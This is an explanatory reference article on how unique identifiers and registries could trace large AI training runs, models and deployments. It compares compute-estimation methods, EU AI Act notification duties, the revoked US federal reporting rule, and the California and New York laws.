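# Unique identifiers and registries for tracing AI training runs and deployments

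## What would be identified, and by whom

A company builds a large AI model through a training run, one very long computation that sets the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds). The company then deploys the model to the public, to business customers or only to its own staff. Traceability is the ability to follow the links from a service in use back to the weights behind it, the run that produced them, the hardware and the company. *From Principles to Practice* (2024), a survey of AI ethics and regulation, defines traceability in a way that requires each of these things to have a unique identity and everyone involved to be able to verify the links.

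Other industries do this routinely. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites examples such as medical device makers, who supply the US Food and Drug Administration with a unique identifier for their products, and chemical suppliers in the EU, who register every substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The paper found little comparable for AI, and governments had to rely on what developers volunteered. Since August 2025, EU law has placed duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, but developers supply that figure themselves, as they do under the other regimes now in force.

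One proposal would give every large training run and every deployment a unique identifier (a code never used for anything else), a timestamp and a code for the legal entity responsible, and keep all three in a registry. Derivatives markets already use similar codes: the Legal Entity Identifier for companies and the Unique Transaction Identifier for individual trades.

### Six things that could carry a code

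At least six things in the life of a model could have an identifier, and each would answer a different question for an authority.

| What carries the code | The authority's question | Who could declare it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Which company answers for this, in court if need be? | The company itself |
| Chip | Which processors did the work, and who owns them? | The maker, seller or owner |
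| Data centre | Where does the hardware stand, and who runs it? | The operator |
| Training run | Which computation produced these weights, when, and how large was it? | The developer, and the operator for the hardware side |
| Model | Which weights are these, and what did their maker build them from? | The developer, or whoever modified the model |
| Deployment | Who offers the model, to whom and in which country? | The company that offers it |

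The other five identifiers are of limited use without the entity code. As McKernon and colleagues point out, a company that registers must name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, and delivering those papers is how a lawsuit or an enforcement action starts. If a run number were not linked to a company, the authority would not know whom to contact. Chips and data centres have the advantage that an inspector can visit and count them.

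A training run is much harder to define than the term suggests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 family, reports that training of the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters (or weights), stopped 466 times during one 54-day period, mostly because hardware failed. If every restart began a new run, Meta would have needed hundreds of identifiers for runs that averaged less than three hours, each far below any legal threshold. A sensible rule therefore treats a run as one continuous or resumed computation that sets or changes a model's weights.

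That deals with the interruptions, but Meta also did the main training in three stages, averaged several saved copies of the weights, and then put the model through six rounds of further training, averaging again along the way. A registry would have to decide in advance whether six such rounds count as one run or six. Its definition would also have to still work when methods change, since some developers may be moving towards models that they update continuously, with no clear start or end.

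The model needs its own identifier because runs and models do not correspond one to one. A single run produces many saved versions, and a finished model can descend from several runs. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes how public model registries such as the Hugging Face Hub also host derivatives: adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model), "student" models that learned from a larger one, and merged models with more than one parent. The recorded links from a model back to its runs and ancestors are called its lineage.

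Deployment is separate from training. After training a model, a developer can copy the weights to other machines. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that the copies that answer users can run on quite different infrastructure from the training supercomputer. Knowing where a company trained a model is therefore little help in finding where it is in use.

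### The identifier, the registry, the duty and the check

A working AI registry scheme needs four parts, any of which can be missing: an identifier; a registry, which is the authoritative list of identifiers and the facts recorded under each; a duty on somebody to report those facts; and a check on what they report. The US programme for dangerous biological agents and toxins has all four. According to McKernon and colleagues, organisations that handle a listed agent must register, stating which agents they hold, who has access and what security they keep, and the authorities then send inspectors to confirm the answers and run background checks on key staff.

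For AI, the first two parts already exist inside some development teams. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team that gave DeepSeek-V4 models further training recorded its work in five stages: two kinds of training, conversion of the weights to a standard format, deployment and testing. Each stage produces a manifest, a file that describes its output. One copy goes into a central registry with separate sections for training runs, artefacts, deployments and evaluations. Another stays in the same folder as the output, so that somebody who has only the weights can trace their lineage. This is ordinary engineering, which suggests that record-keeping would not be the expensive part of a public scheme. But the developer keeps these records for its own purposes, so an outsider would still need a right to see them and a reason to believe them.

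An identifier links records, but it doesn't show that they are true or complete. Ten documents can carry the same run number and all repeat one wrong figure. An auditor also can't check the records by rebuilding the model and comparing the results, as with ordinary software. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, training involves enough randomness that nobody can reconstruct the history of a set of weights afterwards, so the record made at the time is the only authoritative account. If the developer alone made that record, the authority is still relying on the developer's word, even when the record has an identifier.

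### How large was the run?

The most important fact recorded under a run's identifier would be its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second, by contrast, is a speed. Legislators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, it rises roughly with what a model can do, and outsiders have some hope of checking it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out the two standard ways to calculate it.

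The first starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word-fragments that the model reads. To process one token, the model needs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more, which makes six. "Active" matters because some designs use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of them, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

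6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The short formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts. Erben and colleagues report 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed calculation that includes it, so the short formula's estimate is about 6% low. That error is small when legal thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

The second way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

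Peak speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet. NVIDIA lists the H100, the chip Meta used, at 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format and twice that in an 8-bit one, so a report has to state the format. Utilisation is the share of that peak the developer achieves in practice. It is usually 20% to 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Meta reached 38% to 43%. At about 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 16,384 chips would need about 67 days of continuous running to perform Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

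The first method relies on the model's design and the size of its training data, which developers guard, while the second relies on the machines used and the hours they ran, which other people can see. Across 23 models for which both methods were possible, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work that puts the maximum at about two. They recommend that developers report both results.

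Two honest developers can report different compute totals because they may count different things. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds no agreed standard, since most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run (the long first phase, on broad data), while the EU counts cumulatively and includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that other models could reuse, though they acknowledge that this fits poorly with the text of the EU AI Act. A compute figure in a registry is close to meaningless unless the entry also states how the compute was counted and what was included.

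### An invented run

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips from a compute provider, a company that operates data centres and lets out the machines, and trains a model on them for 62.5 days. That is 30 million chip-hours, or 5.4 million seconds on each chip. The peak speed is 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, about that of an H100, and the developer gets 40% utilisation:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 5,400,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP

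An affiliate of the developer then trains the model further, and customers in three countries use the result.

Tracing could fail at any handover in this story. It could fail even before training starts if the developer signs the rental contract through a subsidiary, because the provider's customer file and the registry would then list different companies.

The link between a compute rental and a training run could break, because the provider bills an account for machine-hours and neither side has to put a run number on the invoice. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that compute providers probably already hold enough data to recognise large-scale training and add up the compute used, but that they mostly cannot establish which model a customer deployed, or what data it trained on, without looking at confidential code or data. The provider can therefore confirm the size of a job,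 but linking it to a particular model depends on the developer. If a developer split the work between two providers, each would have a record of only part of it.

The affiliate is probably the weakest point. Erben and colleagues make an educated guess that one phase of Llama's later training, supervised fine-tuning, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the compute used in earlier training. A run of that size is a thirtieth of the EU threshold and would not matter on its own. The authority can add it to the parent model's total only if its registry entry names that model, and somebody has to decide whether the developer or the affiliate must make the entry. The 1% may also be out of date, since the same study puts later training at about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

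The national authority in each of the three countries sees a service with a brand name and perhaps a local reseller. Unless the deployment record includes the model's identifier, none of the authorities can tell that all three services use the same weights, or that a 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP training run produced them.

### Under-reporting and undeclared runs

These breaks can happen through carelessness, but a developer can also mislead on purpose. Where the system depends on self-declaration (a report that the authority accepts from the party concerned without independent confirmation), Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. The developer can under-report, which means declaring the run but giving too low a figure for its compute, or it can leave the run undeclared, so that it never reaches the registry.

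An identifier makes under-reporting easier to detect. To bring the invented run below 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to hide more than three-quarters of its compute. Understating utilisation would not be enough, because at 20%, the bottom of the usual range, the total is still 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and claiming the necessary 9% would attract questions. The developer would therefore also have to misstate the number of chips or days, both of which appear on the provider's invoices. If the provider's record and the developer's declaration carry the same identifier, the authority can find the mismatch with a routine comparison. Without a shared identifier, it must guess which of the provider's bills belong to the declared run.

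The second figure matters because it comes from someone other than the developer. Comparing the developer's own two compute estimates will catch mistakes and clumsy lies, but a developer that understates its chips can understate its tokens to match, and Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison cannot detect fraud. The hypothetical developer rents its chips, but Meta trained Llama 3 on its own clusters, and in a case like that the invoice and the declaration would come from the same company.

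An undeclared run has no identifier and no registry entry to compare with the provider's bill, so the registry looks the same as if the run had never taken place. The authority has to find the run by other means. Erben and colleagues list the options: know-your-customer checks, under which compute providers establish who their largest customers are; a map of the big computing clusters and their owners; models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute; and whistleblowers. It is less clear whether anyone could spot the run from the behaviour of the chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists two relevant problems as unsolved: detecting large training runs without invading developers' privacy, and reliably sorting workloads into training, inference (a finished model answering users) and everything else. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) is more hopeful about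 the sorting, though a customer with something to hide would presumably make it harder.

Identifiers can help indirectly if other parties ask for them. McKernon and colleagues would require businesses that use a frontier model to verify first that its developer has registered it, so a developer that didn't register would lose customers. A compute provider could likewise refuse to start a very large job without a run number. The verification rule works only on models that have outside customers. The proposal requires registration before public deployment, and a company that trained a model and kept it for its own staff would have no customers to check whether it was registered.

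## Notification of large models under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer may have to report a large model to the European Commission, the EU's executive, before training begins. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The duty to report falls on whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before its model goes on the market. The guidelines aren't binding, but they set out how the Commission interprets the Act and intends to enforce it.

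### From the threshold to the notice

Article 51 defines a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties such as testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. A model belongs to the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for example because it has many users, and can adjust the threshold without a new law.

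Erben and colleagues favored raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they doubted that the Commission could properly assess every model above the current threshold. Their projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000 such models, which is too wide a range to plan with. Under the higher threshold, the hypothetical run of 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP would not require notification.

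A developer may have to notify the European Commission of a very large model even if it only uses the model in-house. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, explains that a developer usually places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. It is less clear how the rules apply if a company trains such a model outside the EU and only staff outside the EU use it.

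Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate its total compute before the large pre-training run starts, since companies plan such runs and allocate the machines in advance. If the estimate is above the 10^25 threshold, the two-week period begins. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking the model's compute for the rest of the model's life.

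The notice has to include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. In the guidelines this comes down to a compute figure with two significant figures and a description of how the developer estimated it. For the invented run, the figure would be "4.3 × 10^25 FLOP". Erben and colleagues would ask for much more:

- the number and type of chips in each training phase
- the expected utilisation and the number format
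- the estimation method and its assumptions
- the shortest and longest durations planned, and the expected completion date

With those inputs, the Commission could redo the calculation and might also be able to identify the compute provider from a description of the cluster, neither of which it could do from the total alone.

A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and doesn't belong in the class. The developer must prove this and cannot rely on existing or planned safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If a developer above the threshold never notifies, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the developer gains no legal advantage by waiting.

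### Records, lists and codes

The notice leaves out most details of a training run. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date, but they give it to the AI Office or national authorities only on request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. Annex XI lists the documentation's contents. According to Erben and colleagues, these include the compute used, the training time, the model's design and training process, and known or estimated energy consumption.

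The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, supplies a Model Documentation Form. The completed form is the nearest thing the EU has to a record of a training run, but the developer keeps it in its own files until somebody asks for it. When the AI Office requests information from the form, it must give a legal basis and a purpose, ask only for items strictly necessary to its task, and keep the answers confidential.

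The European Commission does not appear to issue an identifier for a training run or a model. Its web page for developers, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, directs them to a platform called EU SEND to submit notifications, requests for reassessment, reports of serious incidents, and safety documents under the code of practice. Neither the page nor the list of what a notice should contain mentions a number linking these documents. The platform presumably gives each submission a reference, but that would identify the filing rather than the model or run. To connect an incident report with a notification from the year before, an official would probably have to rely on the company's name and the name it chose for the model.

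Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline for the list and doesn't specify what an entry should contain. If an entry is just a name, an outsider could learn that the model is classified as having systemic risk, but not which training run produced it or which services use it.

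Articles 49 and 71 of the Act create a registry, but it covers high-risk AI systems rather than large models. These are products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. A company must register itself and its system in this EU database before the system goes on the market, and most of the database will be public. Under Annex VIII, the company must give its contact details, the system's trade name and any other unambiguous reference that makes it traceable, the system's purpose and status, and the countries where the company offers it. A public body that uses the system must also register and link to the company's entry.

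This is close to the deployment record that the national authorities in the invented example lacked. But Annex VIII has no field for the general-purpose model inside the product, so two registered products could use the same weights without anyone noticing. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest. According to the Council of the EU's summary, the 2025 proposal to amend the Act included lighter registration for companies that conclude that their own system is not high-risk, even though it is used in a high-risk area. In those cases the authority depends most on the company's own judgement.

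### When a developer knows

The duty to notify in advance depends on when a developer "knows" that its model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues describe six moments when a developer might know this.

| Moment | Timing | What the developer has | Weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, a rough parameter count, the maximum compute available | Very high uncertainty |
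| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | An architecture, the amount of data, a preliminary plan | Compute estimate still uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A design tested in smaller runs | The method may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | A final configuration and committed machines | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | The company has already committed the money |
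| Completion | Usually 2–6 months later | The final compute total | Too late to prevent anything |

They prefer the point when the developer commits resources, because by then it has a confident estimate but hasn't yet spent most of the compute. Their dates are slightly inconsistent. The table puts this point days to two weeks before training. In the study's summary, developers are sufficiently certain one to three weeks before training, and the recommended time for a first notice is when they settle the allocation of compute, typically three to four weeks before.

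The difference matters because developers have up to two weeks to notify the Commission. If a developer commits its machines ten days before training and takes the full two weeks, the Commission learns of the run four days after it starts. Only a developer that commits at least 14 days ahead is certain to notify by the first day of training. With a trigger this late, the Commission gets advance warning only if developers follow the requirement to notify "without delay".

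A developer can also know that a run will exceed 10^25 without knowing exactly how large it will be. For a run close to the threshold, the study's choice looks sensible, since an earlier estimate could easily fall on the wrong side. But the invented run's chip-hours take it past the threshold even at the lowest usual utilisation, so the developer could know this when it signs the rental contract, perhaps months before training. The developer could reply that it hadn't yet decided to use all those hours on one model, which might well be true at the planning stage. Still, under the guidelines, notice is due once a developer can reasonably foresee that crossing is reasonably likely, which is a lower standard than the study's "high-confidence" estimate.

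If the duty to notify began only when a model met the threshold, notice could come much later. The hypothetical run passes 10^25 FLOP on its fifteenth day. With two weeks to notify, the developer could wait until day 29, when training would be almost half done.

Early notice is limited because there is no model to test yet. A developer that wants to argue that its model should not be in the class also has little evidence at that point beyond forecasts and comparisons with existing models. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest notifying in stages, with more detail once training is complete and again when the model is final.

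### Where a run starts and ends

The European Commission avoids much of the trouble of defining a run by regulating the model instead. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, after any small experiments, and everything the developer does to the model afterwards, or has done on its behalf, belongs to the same model. Meta's training, with its hundreds of interruptions and six later rounds, would count as producing one model and need one notice. This works well for notification but is rather coarse for tracing, because the version that customers use after two years of updates is still legally the model in the original notice. The developer must update its documentation but need not file a separate entry for each round of training. A registry meant for tracing would have to add version or run numbers under each model's entry.

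Continuous training has no fixed end, so it has no moment of commitment to a particular run. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should then arise when a developer commits to a training regime that it projects will pass the threshold within a defined period. They don't propose a length for that period. A developer training continuously on 5,000 chips like those in the invented run, at the same 40% utilisation, would use about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days and 1.6 × 10^25 in 90, so it would have to notify under a 90-day period but not a 30-day one. Monitoring the cumulative total, as the guidelines require, would reveal the crossing in either case, after about 58 days, though perhaps with little advance notice.

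Large-scale post-training, meaning heavy further training of an existing model, shortens the timeline. The developer already has an architecture and may need fewer experiments, so the second and third moments in the table can shrink or disappear. A model that finished training below the threshold may also cross it later. When a different company does the further training, Erben and colleagues would require notice as soon as it is reasonably certain that the original compute plus the new compute will exceed the threshold. The second company therefore needs the first company's compute figure, which nobody had to report to the Commission if the original model was below 10^25.

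The EU regulates companies that modify another company's model mainly through a one-third rule. Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* describes the spring 2025 draft, under which a company would take on the duties for models with systemic risk if it used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP to modify a model. At the time, the AI Office knew of no modification that large. The final guidelines changed the threshold to a third of the original model's training compute and kept the fixed figure for cases in which the modifier can neither find out nor estimate that compute.

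Who has to report depends on the corporate relationship. If the affiliate in the hypothetical run trains the model further on the developer's behalf, that training is part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer must add the compute to its total. If the affiliate acts for itself, the one-third rule applies.

Light fine-tuning, at about 1% of the original compute, would fall far below either version of the rule. But if later training took about 20% of the total, as for DeepSeek-R1, the affiliate would use a quarter as much compute as the original developer, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the draft's fixed limit but below 1.4 × 10^25, a third of the original 4.3 × 10^25, so on the final test alone the affiliate would not become responsible for the new model. It could use more compute than the Act's threshold for an entire model and have nothing to report,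 because the original model used so much.

### Comparing two estimates

Developers give a single figure in the notice. Erben and colleagues want them to report both the hardware-based and the model-based estimate, and would use the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) to determine whether the model is above the threshold. They would treat an implausibly large difference between the estimates, such as a factor of more than ten, as evidence that the developer has broken the rules.

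A smaller gap proves little, because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. This difference matters most near the threshold. Two honest estimates might be 8 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25, and a developer that reports only one would naturally choose the lower one. If it reports both, their geometric mean is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, so the developer has to notify.

The choice of mean also affects how hard it is to cheat. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run falsifies the model-based estimate but gives the correct hardware estimate because it fears that the compute provider will be asked. To get the geometric mean below 10^25, it has to claim a model-based estimate below 2.3 × 10^24, which is nearly 19 times too low and would set off the tenfold alarm. An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower estimate. With that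 mean, the false estimate needs to be only seven to eight times too low, which would not set off the alarm. If the EU adopts this check, it should use the geometric mean.

Neither version helps if the developer falsifies both estimates consistently. For example, the invented run might train a model with 400 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens.

| | Real run | False report |
|---|---|---|
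| Chips | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Days of training | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% |
| Active parameters | 400 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 18 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| Estimate from hardware | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Estimate from the model | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

The developer has divided two numbers by five, and the false estimates agree perfectly, more closely than most honestly reported pairs would. The utilisation is also ordinary, so nothing in the report looks odd.

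Erben and colleagues suggest a third estimate, based on the energy used in training. A dishonest developer would have to keep each extra figure consistent with the others, but the energy figure may also come from the developer, through the Annex XI documentation. They conclude that direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

A model that performs better than expected for its declared compute could also indicate that the developer underreported compute, but there are innocent explanations. In one case that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on specialised data raised a small model's score on a standard maths benchmark from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. A surprisingly good result would justify asking for documents but wouldn't prove that the developer had hidden a large part of the run.

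### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission relied on informal cooperation for the first year and could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission will use its powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. It can have the developer turn off logging of the evaluators' activity,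 and it can appoint outside experts after checking their ties to the company. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market based on an apparent infringement, before formal proceedings begin.

These powers are strong for finding out what a model can do, but less suited to finding out how much compute went into it. With the weights and the code, an expert could count the active parameters, but the developer in the table reported those truthfully and misreported the numbers of tokens and chips. The machines that host a finished model also may not be the ones that trained it. The Commission can also demand documents, and training logs or rental invoices would be more useful here than the weights.

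No fine for a missing or false notification appears to have been made public so far. The best evidence of how developers behave concerns a different duty in Article 53, which requires them to publish a summary of the content used for training, in the format set by the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported finding no such summary from the leading developers, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about their data, far less than the template requires. Of the five summaries it found and assessed, four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, so a small team can evidently produce one.

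Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, supported the research, and the researchers want more disclosure, but anyone can easily confirm that a public document is missing. The researchers suspect that the companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. If so, the finding is a warning about relying on self-declaration without a penalty, but it doesn't show how the same companies will behave now that there is one. Nobody outside the Commission can make a similar count of missing notifications, because developers submit notifications confidentially, and the Commission's page for developers explains how to notify without naming anyone who has.

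## Training-run reports and company registration in the United States

In 2023 the US federal government set out to collect reports on individual training runs and on the computing clusters large enough to carry them out. The EU doesn't ask for such reports. The US attempt ended in January 2025, before regular reporting had started. The states that have passed laws on large AI models since then mostly regulate companies and the models they release, and only New York is known to keep a register.

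### The federal reports

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from two groups. The first was companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model," the order's term for a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The second was anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster. They had to report its location and total computing power.

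The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, began with a mandatory survey of the companies it knew about in January 2024. That September it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the reports regular. US companies and residents would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they were doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

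- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second

The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the bureau planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

The notice itself was a short email, due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would then send questions, and the company had 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete it had 14 days to fix them, and it had seven days to reply to any follow-up. The questions had to cover four subjects:

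- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from interference
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security

The proposed rule had no identifier for a run. The bureau could have added one, since it controlled the form of the answers.

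The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the military. The bureau argued that defence suppliers would come to rely on these models, so the government had to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure. This is an indirect justification for overseeing AI safety, but the Act gives the president strong powers to demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The proposed rule used only the power to ask questions, though the government could have used the others if an answer looked wrong.

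### What the thresholds would have caught

The invented run from earlier in this reference, at 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been too small to report, and so would the cluster it ran on. The cluster's 20,000 chips have a combined peak of about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the cluster threshold. Reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed or 50,000 at their 8-bit speed. The rule didn't specify which speed to use, so two owners of identical clusters could have reached different conclusions about whether to report.

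A training run can also exceed its reporting threshold on a cluster that falls below the cluster threshold. If the hypothetical developer ran its 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^26 operations after about 145 days. It would then have to report the run, but nobody would have to report the cluster, so the bureau would have no second source for the size of the run.

The second report would have been more useful for clusters above the threshold. A cluster of 100,000 such chips can perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days at the same utilisation. If its owner reported no large training run for a year, the bureau could reasonably ask how the chips had been used. The owner might answer that they were serving users or that a customer had rented them. A customer who rented them should have reported any such run, but the rule didn't require either party to name the other.

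Another gap came from the definition of a run. The bureau defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. But the threshold applied to "any AI model training run", and the rule did not tell developers to add successive runs together. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for later training, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, yet the developer could argue that neither run was reportable. The EU avoids this by counting a model's compute cumulatively.

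### Quarterly notices

The federal scheme would usually have given officials more warning than the EU's. Each notice covered a company's plans for the next six months, and the filing dates were about three months apart, so any run planned at least three months ahead would generally have appeared in a notice before it began. Erben and colleagues put infrastructure planning 3 to 12 months before training, which suggests that the notices would have covered most very large runs.

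With fixed reporting dates, however, a company could finish a short run before having to report it. A company that decided on 16 April to start a two-month run on 1 May could have finished it before the next notice was due on 15 July.

An unusual provision of the rule would have required any company that had notified the bureau of a large run or cluster to keep filing for the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had no such activity. This would have made undeclared runs riskier, because a company hiding one would have had to send the government a false statement on a particular date, rather than stay silent and later claim that it had misunderstood the rules. But the provision would have applied only to companies that had already reported a run or cluster.

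### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had not finalized the rule, which appears never to have taken effect. The revocation didn't change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

The federal process under Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, is voluntary. A company that wants to keep a run secret can stay out, so the process can't produce a complete list of runs. Proposals for stronger federal rules include the FRONTIER Act, a draft bill from the AI developer Anthropic, and a disclosure framework that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation put forward in October 2026. Their value for tracing depends largely on whether developers would have to declare every large run or only publish information about themselves and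 their released models.

### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

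The law does not require registration. The state learns about a model from the developer's website when the model is released, and about a training run only if the developer chooses to mention it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may be the state's best chance of learning about a run that a company has concealed.

### New York's register of companies

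New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law but adds a register. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the state opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until 1 January to sign up.

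The act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even partly, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The registration section, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the statement to include:

- the company's identity and every name it does business under
- its main address and any offices in New York
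- everyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held developer, and anyone who did in the previous five years, or at least 50% of a publicly traded one
- three contacts, the first of whom must handle questions from the authorities

New York therefore registers the company, and the registration doesn't have to list its models, its training runs or the hardware it uses. The section doesn't provide for a registration number either. The portal may well assign a number to each account but, like a filing reference in the EU's system, that number wouldn't identify a model.

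The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes or if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". But the statement doesn't have to say which frontier models the company owns, so if a developer sold one and didn't update its entry, no one could tell from the register.

The state could fix this without a new law. The section also requires a statement to contain "all the information required by the office", meaning the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's financial regulator. That wording arguably allows DIGIT to require a list of models, each with its training compute and dates.

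In its present form, the register solves part of the entity problem. DIGIT will publish the list of registered companies without their contact details, and officials will know whom to call. But the ownership details cover only the developer's owners, so a subsidiary that rented chips for the developer would appear only if the developer also did business under the subsidiary's name.

| | Proposed federal rule, 2024 | New York, from 2027 |
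|---|---|---|
| Company | Identified by its quarterly notice | Registered, with owners and contacts |
| Planned training run | Notified if expected within six months | Not reported |
| Large computing cluster | Reported by whoever acquired or built it | Not reported |
| Released model | Covered by the bureau's questions | Described on the developer's website |
| Amount of compute | Known to exceed the threshold, with more detail if the bureau asked | Known to exceed the threshold |
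| Identifier for a run | None provided for | None provided for |

### When a company has to register

A new developer would normally have to register before or during its first frontier training run. According to the New York State Senate's text of the full act, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has begun training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. After that, it can train any number of further models without telling the state.

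The revenue test exempts some developers from registration. A well-funded company with annual revenue below $500 million could train a frontier model and would only have to publish a basic report at release and report serious incidents. The act counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid registration by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

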